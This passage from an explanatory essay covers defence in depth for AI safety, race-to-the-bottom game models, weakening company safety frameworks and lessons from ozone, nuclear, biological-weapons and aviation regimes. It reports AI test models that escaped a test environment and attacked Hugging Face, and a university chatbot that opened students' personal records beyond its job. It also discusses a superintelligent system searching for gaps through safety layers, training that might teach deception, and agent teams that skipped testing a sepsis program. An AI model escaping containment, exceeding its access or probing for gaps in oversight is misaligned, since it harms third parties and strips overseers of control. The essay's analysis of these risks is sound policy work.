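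Debate and representation engineering overlap much less in how they can fail, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Both would still fail if good behaviour did not carry over to new situations. Only Scientist AI avoids this problem, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies in a race a reason not to build it. Commercial pressure therefore weakens existing layers and also keeps out some of the layers least like them.

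Dung and Mai did not base their table on experiments, and they do not estimate how likely each condition is. A condition that defeats six techniques but almost never occurs would matter less than a likely one that defeats two. They call the work exploratory and say their lists are incomplete. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For instance, the table shows iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They cover only ways of making a model safe. Outside measures such as security, audits or treaties might fail under quite different conditions.

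### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

The calculations so far assume that adding a layer does not weaken the others. But people who know someone else is checking may check less carefully, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 per cent of faults. If adding a second reviewer makes both relax and miss 40 per cent each, together they will miss 16 per cent even if their errors are independent, which is worse than the first reviewer did alone.

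AI agents seem to have a similar problem. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the available data. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model.

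With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

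In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap in the sepsis task well but the gap in the news task poorly.

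Extra checking did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system and, separately, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

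Averaged over the five models, the lead and the document together raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15. They seem to have worked differently. The lead got more of the testing and fixing done. The document did not, but it probably made the agents' individual decisions more cautious.

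All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and nine software agents are only loosely analogous to companies, auditors and regulators. Still, those institutions could easily make the same mistake. A regulator may assume that the company has tested a model thoroughly, while the company may treat the regulator's approval as proof that the testing was thorough. Giving one body clear overall responsibility would address this, but a great deal would then depend on that body.

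### An adversary that looks for the gaps

The most serious objection to relying on layers is that a superintelligent system might search for a way through them. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the layers open and close at random in Reason's model, which draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. People can already defeat several layers on purpose. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. *AI safety mindset* likens AI safety to computer security, where defenders must expect intelligent opponents to look for any flaw.

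Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans would get past four independent layers. A system that chose a single plan at random would almost certainly fail. If it could try 10,000 random plans without penalty, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that worked. If it could tell in advance which plans would work, it would need only one attempt. The layers could be perfectly independent in ordinary use and still fail together, because an adversary would have chosen a plan that defeats them all. Yang did not test safeguards against such an adversary, but warns that even two that appear independent offer no assurance against one. On this view, a single barrier that the system cannot break would protect better than any number of breakable ones.

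Defenders of layered protection can reply that an adversary has to learn where the gaps are. If people shut a system down after its first failed attempt, it can't search by trial and error. The first dangerous systems also may not be superintelligent. Weaker ones may get past one layer and be stopped by the next, which would show developers where the gaps are while mistakes are still survivable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expects no single moment when AI becomes generally intelligent, because abilities develop unevenly. It argues that safety will take defence in depth and a lot of infrastructure rather than one brilliant idea.

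The reply depends on capabilities growing gradually enough for problems to appear first in weaker systems, and on people acting on that warning. The IAEA group wrote that having several levels of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing. An AI company would need a similar rule, or it would treat each failed layer as a reason to rely on the rest. The repair also has to remove the problem and not just the evidence of it. Dung and Mai warn that using representation engineering in training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. Layers are therefore most useful against systems that are not yet good at finding gaps. They would help with a much stronger system mainly if developers had used the earlier warnings to make it safe without having to outwit it.

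## Can competition between AI developers be made to raise safety?

Competition puts pressure on all of a company's safeguards at once, so it could undo much of what they achieve together. It can lower safety standards (a race to the bottom) or raise them (a race to the top). Which happens depends on how much a company loses by being cautious and on what it expects its rivals to do.

### A model of the race to the bottom

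*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

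A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But if it does win, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

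s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en (enmity multiplied by the number of teams), the teams choose complete safety. For example, when µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Let ∆ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆, and that is also what it can expect to receive. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

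s = ∆/e

A more careful leader would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 therefore accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one with an advantage of 1 or more can be completely safe.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
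|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Greater enmity raises the danger, and more teams usually do too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and encouraging teams to merge, although mergers would concentrate power and might break competition law. Another way to lower enmity is a windfall clause, in which developers promise to share any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a clause to the model.

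Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once they can see that two of them are close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. But more information doesn't always increase the danger. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78 per cent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent when each knows both.

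This is a reason for caution about some kinds of transparency. The model concerns knowledge of what rivals can build, not how careful they are, but safety reports often contain both. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promises to publish information about the capability tests behind major releases. This can help the public judge OpenAI's decisions, but it can also show competitors how far behind they are. An inspector who saw everything but published only whether a company had met its safety standard would tell rivals less about their position, though the public would have to trust the inspector.

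People also seem to take more risks when they see they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain their behaviour. However, participants in a laboratory game cannot cause a real catastrophe, and company boards may behave differently.

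### How checks and penalties change the incentives

The 2013 model lets nobody make a binding promise or punish a rival. Adding these possibilities can change what a self-interested developer should do. Suppose two developers can each hold back or race. The table shows what a developer receives for each choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

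This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and receive 2, although each would receive 4 if both held back.

If a lone racer received 3 instead of 5, the developers would be in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each developer would do best to hold back if its rival held back and to race if its rival raced. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds. With 5 for the lone racer, the condition becomes 4p > 2 + 3p, which is impossible because p would have to exceed 2.

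Inspections and penalties together can turn the first game into the second. Suppose the developers agree to hold back, inspectors catch half of all violations, and a lone violator who gets caught loses 4. The average payoff for racing alone then falls from 5 to 3. The two measures reinforce each other, because either one by itself would leave the payoff at 5.

The developers would still need to trust each other. A developer that thought its rival 60 per cent likely to hold back would race, even though both would be better off if both held back. A regulator that could also punish both developers when both raced would remove much of this difficulty. With the same penalty and rate of detection, developers would gain nothing on average when both raced, so each would do better to hold back if there was any chance that its rival would too.

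Customers can also penalize developers that ignore safety. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but the public may discover that a developer has ignored safety and refuse its product. A developer that ignores safety and works twice as fast as a careful rival would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. If the public found out more than a quarter of the time, the developer's average share would fall below half. The calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which could still make the risk worthwhile.

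Developers who expect to meet again can punish each other by ending their restraint. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reviews the conditions under which this can sustain cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, suppose each developer holds back until it detects the other racing, after which both race for good. Let δ be the probability that the race continues for another round, and suppose detection takes k rounds. Cheating brings 5 a round before detection and 2 afterwards, compared with a steady 4, so holding back pays if

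4 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ

or δᵏ ≥ 1/3. If detection takes one round, a 33 per cent chance that the race continues is enough. If it takes three, the chance must be at least 69 per cent. Recursive self-improvement could make this harder, because a developer that pulled far enough ahead might win before anyone had time to respond.

How much a lone racer can expect to gain is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate its benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose winning alone is worth 10 and losing control is worth 0. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent would value racing alone at 5, while someone who puts it at 70 per cent would value it at 3, so the two would be playing different games.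 If evidence of danger convinced developers, it could therefore partly substitute for a penalty on racing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply similar reasoning to states. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race.

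### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help society oversee the whole industry. He does not mean that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds dangerous AI.

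The 2013 model gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose that better recruits and more loyal customers make up for half of the speed a team loses by taking precautions. Its score is then c − 0.5s. Since only the order of the scores matters, this is equivalent to doubling µ. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent. The market can therefore improve safety even if caution still puts a company at a net disadvantage, although the remaining danger in this example is very high.

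Amodei's mechanism works only if a practice is visible as well as cheap enough for rivals to copy. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it has properly isolated the computers on which it tests dangerous models. Amodei calls the practice only "X", which makes it hard to check what other companies changed. He also has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors.

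He says the race to the top works best when led from the front, because the leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, though it still works to some extent from behind. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. By November 2026 he had concluded that companies also needed to slow down, and was calling for legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development.

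The model supports both sides of this argument. A larger lead allows the leader to be safer, which favours having a careful company in front. But a careful company that joins the race adds a competitor. In the five-team case, a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 72 per cent. To cancel this out, the newcomer's example would have to reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions by about 15 per cent for every team. And if the real race is less predictable than in the model, one of the followers may win after cutting its precautions to catch up.

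### What has happened to company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks have spread from one developer to another. Three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In footnotes to the 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

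By mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. The three Chinese companies in the index had published no framework. Competition alone does not explain the recent revisions, which companies made as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

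Promises to stop have fared worse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI loosened an earlier limit on releasing models above "medium" risk and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

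These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer but would still let it move most of the way there. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set a floor for the industry, and the others would only have to stay slightly above it.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. It warned in its policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July, according to its list of changes.

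Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind's revised framework covers more risks than before, including manipulation and misalignment, but does not make clear who could halt a release without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework describes risks in more detail and has provisions on loss of control. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

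A developer in an assurance game would say that it would hold back if its rivals did, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma has a strong incentive to say the same, since it would benefit if its rivals believed it and stopped. A developer's willingness to accept inspections and penalties is therefore better evidence than such a statement of which game it thinks it is playing.

OpenAI's framework was tested in the summer of 2026. Some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)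 describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models it planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. The new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

This is evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety, because OpenAI accepted delays and expense while its rivals kept working. However, the breach at Hugging Face may have influenced the decision as much as the framework did, and OpenAI itself decided what its rule required. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026.

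The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff had divided the work by subject. TNW points out that this could bring risk assessment closer to engineering but could also leave no single team with an overall view. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership could already reject its internal safety group's advice.

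### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to make a race to the top happen. By making safety practices easy to compare, it hopes to put pressure on companies' reputations. Seven outside experts graded the companies for the Summer 2026 edition, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute gave these results, with scores on a scale where an A is worth 4:

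| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
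| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta improved, while four did worse. That is a poor result for a race to the top, though six months is short and the experts graded by judgement, so a small fall may partly reflect stricter marking. The gap between the last two columns is more telling, because every company that earned better than an F for its framework got a lower grade for existential safety, which concerns the dangers of losing control of very advanced AI. Outsiders can see a framework, and writing one takes fairly little effort, whereas making superintelligence safe may require work that customers never notice.

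A ranking also rewards a company for beating its rivals, whatever standard they have reached. Anthropic came first with a C+, and could stay first without improving if nobody overtook it. Weaker practices can also spread between companies in the same way as stronger ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

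## Has coordinated containment worked for other dangerous technologies?

Company promises tend to weaken under competition, but governments have sometimes overcome the same pressure in other fields by combining several measures. They have used such combinations for ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and civil aviation, with very different results. The evidence that the measures reinforced each other comes mainly from the order of events and from what happened where a measure was missing, because none of these cases was run as an experiment.

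### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The OECD points out that these chemicals do the same damage wherever they are released. A country that gives them up alone therefore bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

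Members of the protocol may not trade the controlled substances with non-members. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners, so joining became more attractive. The trade ban worked like the penalty on a developer that races alone, but it did not help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1990 the members created a fund for this purpose, and China and India joined within two years. The ban and the fund probably each achieved more because of the other, since the ban gave countries a reason to join and the fund helped poorer ones afford it.

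Tighter targets and better substitutes also reinforced each other in a virtuous circle. The original protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, but that gave chemical companies enough reason to develop alternatives. Once alternatives were on the way, stricter limits looked cheaper. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Each tighter limit meant a larger expected market for substitutes.

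The protocol's design helped to keep this going. Members must take account of regular scientific assessments, which hundreds of experts write and review. The latest is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), with the full report due at the end of the year. Members can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without a new round of ratification, but adding a chemical takes longer because each country has to ratify the amendment. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–7 July 2023* (2023), members also set up a committee at their 1992 meeting to examine countries that might be breaking the rules. After the committee's first six years, the political scientist David Victor judged that it had already contributed significantly to the protocol's success.

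Production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98 per cent since 1990. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because the chemicals stay in the air for decades, and the weather changes the size of the Antarctic ozone hole from year to year. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency, the WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather and reports an estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10 to 20 per cent) larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

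The substitutes caused new problems. The first replacements, HCFCs, also harmed ozone, so members had to phase them out. The next, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. Members agreed to cut them only in 2016. *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (Du Toit, 2023) gives the atmospheric lifetime of one of them, HFC-23, as 228 years.

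There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after every country should have stopped making it. Official reports had missed this. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) reports that the members' own analyses then identified a range of weaknesses in the protocol's institutions. The monitoring network is now shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), so a future violation could be harder to spot.

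### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised never to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these other members are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their rules on sales. The United States also promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, which reduces their need for nuclear weapons of their own.

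Several of these measures support one another. Exporters can refuse to supply a country that rejects inspections, which gives it a reason to accept them. Inspections also make exports less risky. An ally that trusts an American guarantee can sign the treaty more easily, and inspections reassure it that its neighbours are keeping their promises.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, including the original five. The other four are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. That is much better than Kennedy feared, but some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway, and nobody can say how much of the difference is due to inspections and how much to alliances. The number of nuclear states also doesn't measure the danger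 of war. Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war so far has led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

For two decades, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that countries had declared, which left a serious gap. Iraq accepted these inspections while building a separate, undeclared nuclear programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered more intrusive inspections, which exposed the programme. According to Mayhew (2023), this discovery greatly sped up reforms that countries had already been discussing. PNNL, an American government laboratory, notes that events in North Korea also helped show that the IAEA was not equipped to find undeclared activities.

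The IAEA's governing board approved the main remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. It was part of a wider effort to give inspectors more information, more access and better tools, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1999). By early 2021, the protocol was in force in 136 of the agency's 172 member states, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran. The failure in Iraq did lead to better inspections, but it took a war to reveal the problem, and countries can still decline the protocol.

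In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had secretly developed the technical basis for enriching uranium on an industrial scale, and soon afterwards concluded that Iran had deceived inspectors for 20 years (Carnegie Endowment, 2015).

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Its promise not to build nuclear weapons and its duty to accept inspections both depended on membership, so it could escape both by leaving. Measures that reinforce each other because they share a legal basis can also lapse together, which is a kind of common-cause failure.

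### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

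That programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. They included at least seven reserve factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. The ban may have discouraged other countries, but it did not cause the American decision to disarm, which the Nixon administration had already announced in 1969.

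Without inspections, outsiders learned the most from people who left the programme. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme, Leitenberg writes, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners into its military facilities. Talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

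Honest countries also had no good way to prove that they were complying. After 1969, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision to cheat, but a suspicious government would have had no inspectors' reports to check the story against.

Negotiation failed, but the United States and the European Union paid to convert many of the Soviet facilities outside the defence ministry to civilian work, which gave them access to the facilities and assurance that the new work was legitimate. As with the ozone fund, paying for the change made compliance more attractive, and here it also made compliance easier to check.

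### Civil aviation

Regulators certify each type of airliner before it can carry passengers. When one crashes, an independent body investigates to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes in confidence, often with some protection from punishment. Each measure makes up for something the others lack. Certification can't anticipate every fault, and investigators normally learn about a fault only after a serious accident, but a confidential report may reveal it beforehand.

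In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed hitting the ground on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the American authorities set up a national confidential reporting system, run by NASA. Regulators also began to require equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 87 per cent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones, and attributes the drop to better navigation displays and terrain warnings.

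Flying has become much safer. In 1959 there were 40 fatal accidents per million flights, according to AviationPros' *Global Air Travel Last Year*. Airbus gives a rate of 0.39 for 2005 and 0.09 for 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out the crash of a Boeing 787 that June, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11. Single years can mislead, but Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent from the previous decade to the latest one, while the number of flights rose by 22 per cent.

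An airline passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every ten years, according to MIT News' *Study*. Arnold Barnett, who led the research, suggests that technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators all contributed. Institutions probably do matter, because the death rate per boarding in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times that in the safest group, even though airlines everywhere buy from much the same manufacturers. However, poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and less well-equipped airports, which may explain part of the gap.

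Aviation's safety measures failed together on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator did not fully understand a new automatic system that could push the plane's nose down. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 revealed the problem, but airlines kept flying the model until a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

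### How AI compares

The table compares the conditions that made these technologies easier or harder to contain. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Civil aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible materials | yes | mostly | no | yes | chips, but not software |
| Few suppliers | yes | yes | no | yes | for advanced chips |
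| Agreed harm | yes | mostly | yes | yes | disputed |
| Available substitutes | yes | alliances, for some | other weapons | not needed | few |
| Slow change | yes | yes | fairly | yes | no |
| Chance to learn from accidents | little | some | little, because of secrecy | yes | yes, for smaller failures |

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because only a few firms can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. The model itself is more like a germ, because people can copy it and keep it almost anywhere. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence with widely accessible hardware. Controlling advanced chips would therefore become less effective as algorithms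 improved.

Scholars disagree about the nuclear comparison. Some propose an international agency to regulate superintelligence. Others want an international monopoly on the most advanced research, modelled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues think such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long prevented international control of atomic energy. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher whom they cite, rejects non-proliferation as an approach to the misuse of AI. She argues that once one developer reaches a dangerous capability, others can reach it ever more cheaply, so it is better to use the time before they catch up to prepare defences.

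Rendall and colleagues find a more promising precedent in permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It needed no treaty or inspections to do so, because the United States was itself safer if Soviet weapons could not be used without permission. A country that finds a way to align superintelligence would have a similar reason to share it. However, a method that also made AI more useful might help a rival in other ways, so this precedent fits some safety research better than the rest.

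The ozone case is an encouraging precedent for acting while the harm is still uncertain, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The signatories accepted a modest first step and a procedure for revising it, and later assessments strengthened the case for going further. Governments that disagree about superintelligence could start the same way. They would face a harder problem, though, because some people believe that the country leading in superintelligence could dominate the world, and hardly anyone believed that about the country using the most CFCs.

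The greatest difference from the ozone case may be that advanced AI lacks substitutes. CFC buyers wanted cold food or a working spray can, and other chemicals or designs could provide those. The abilities that make advanced AI dangerous are the same ones its buyers want. A narrower system might satisfy someone who only wants to predict the weather or the structure of a protein, but not a company that wants to automate all its research or a government that wants an advantage in every field. Safer designs would have to do nearly as much as dangerous ones before targets could encourage the development of substitutes and substitutes could make stricter targets possible, as happened with ozone.

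Earlier regimes also moved slowly compared with AI development. The Montreal Protocol's members ended most CFC production in industrial countries nine years after their first agreement, which was fast for diplomacy. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program to adopt a new model agreement for inspections. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time. An AI treaty would therefore need something like the ozone regime's power to tighten limits without fresh ratification, and probably much more frequent assessments. Even then, it might not keep up with recursive self-improvement.

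AI produces plenty of accidents to learn from, but people often fail to record them. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) includes an auditor's account of a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record. The European Union's AI Act would not have required one, because its duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, does not apply until December 2027 and excludes near misses. The same source notes that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that the company's test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

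August proposes that developers be required to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and give independent auditors access to their test environments as well as their finished products. These rules would provide much of the oversight that aviation has and AI lacks, and August stresses that none of them requires anyone to slow down. That makes them easier to adopt, but it leaves out one of aviation regulators' most important powers, which is to ground every aircraft of a type until investigators understand why one crashed. With superintelligence, such a power would have to work before the first major accident, since people might not get the chance to use it afterwards.

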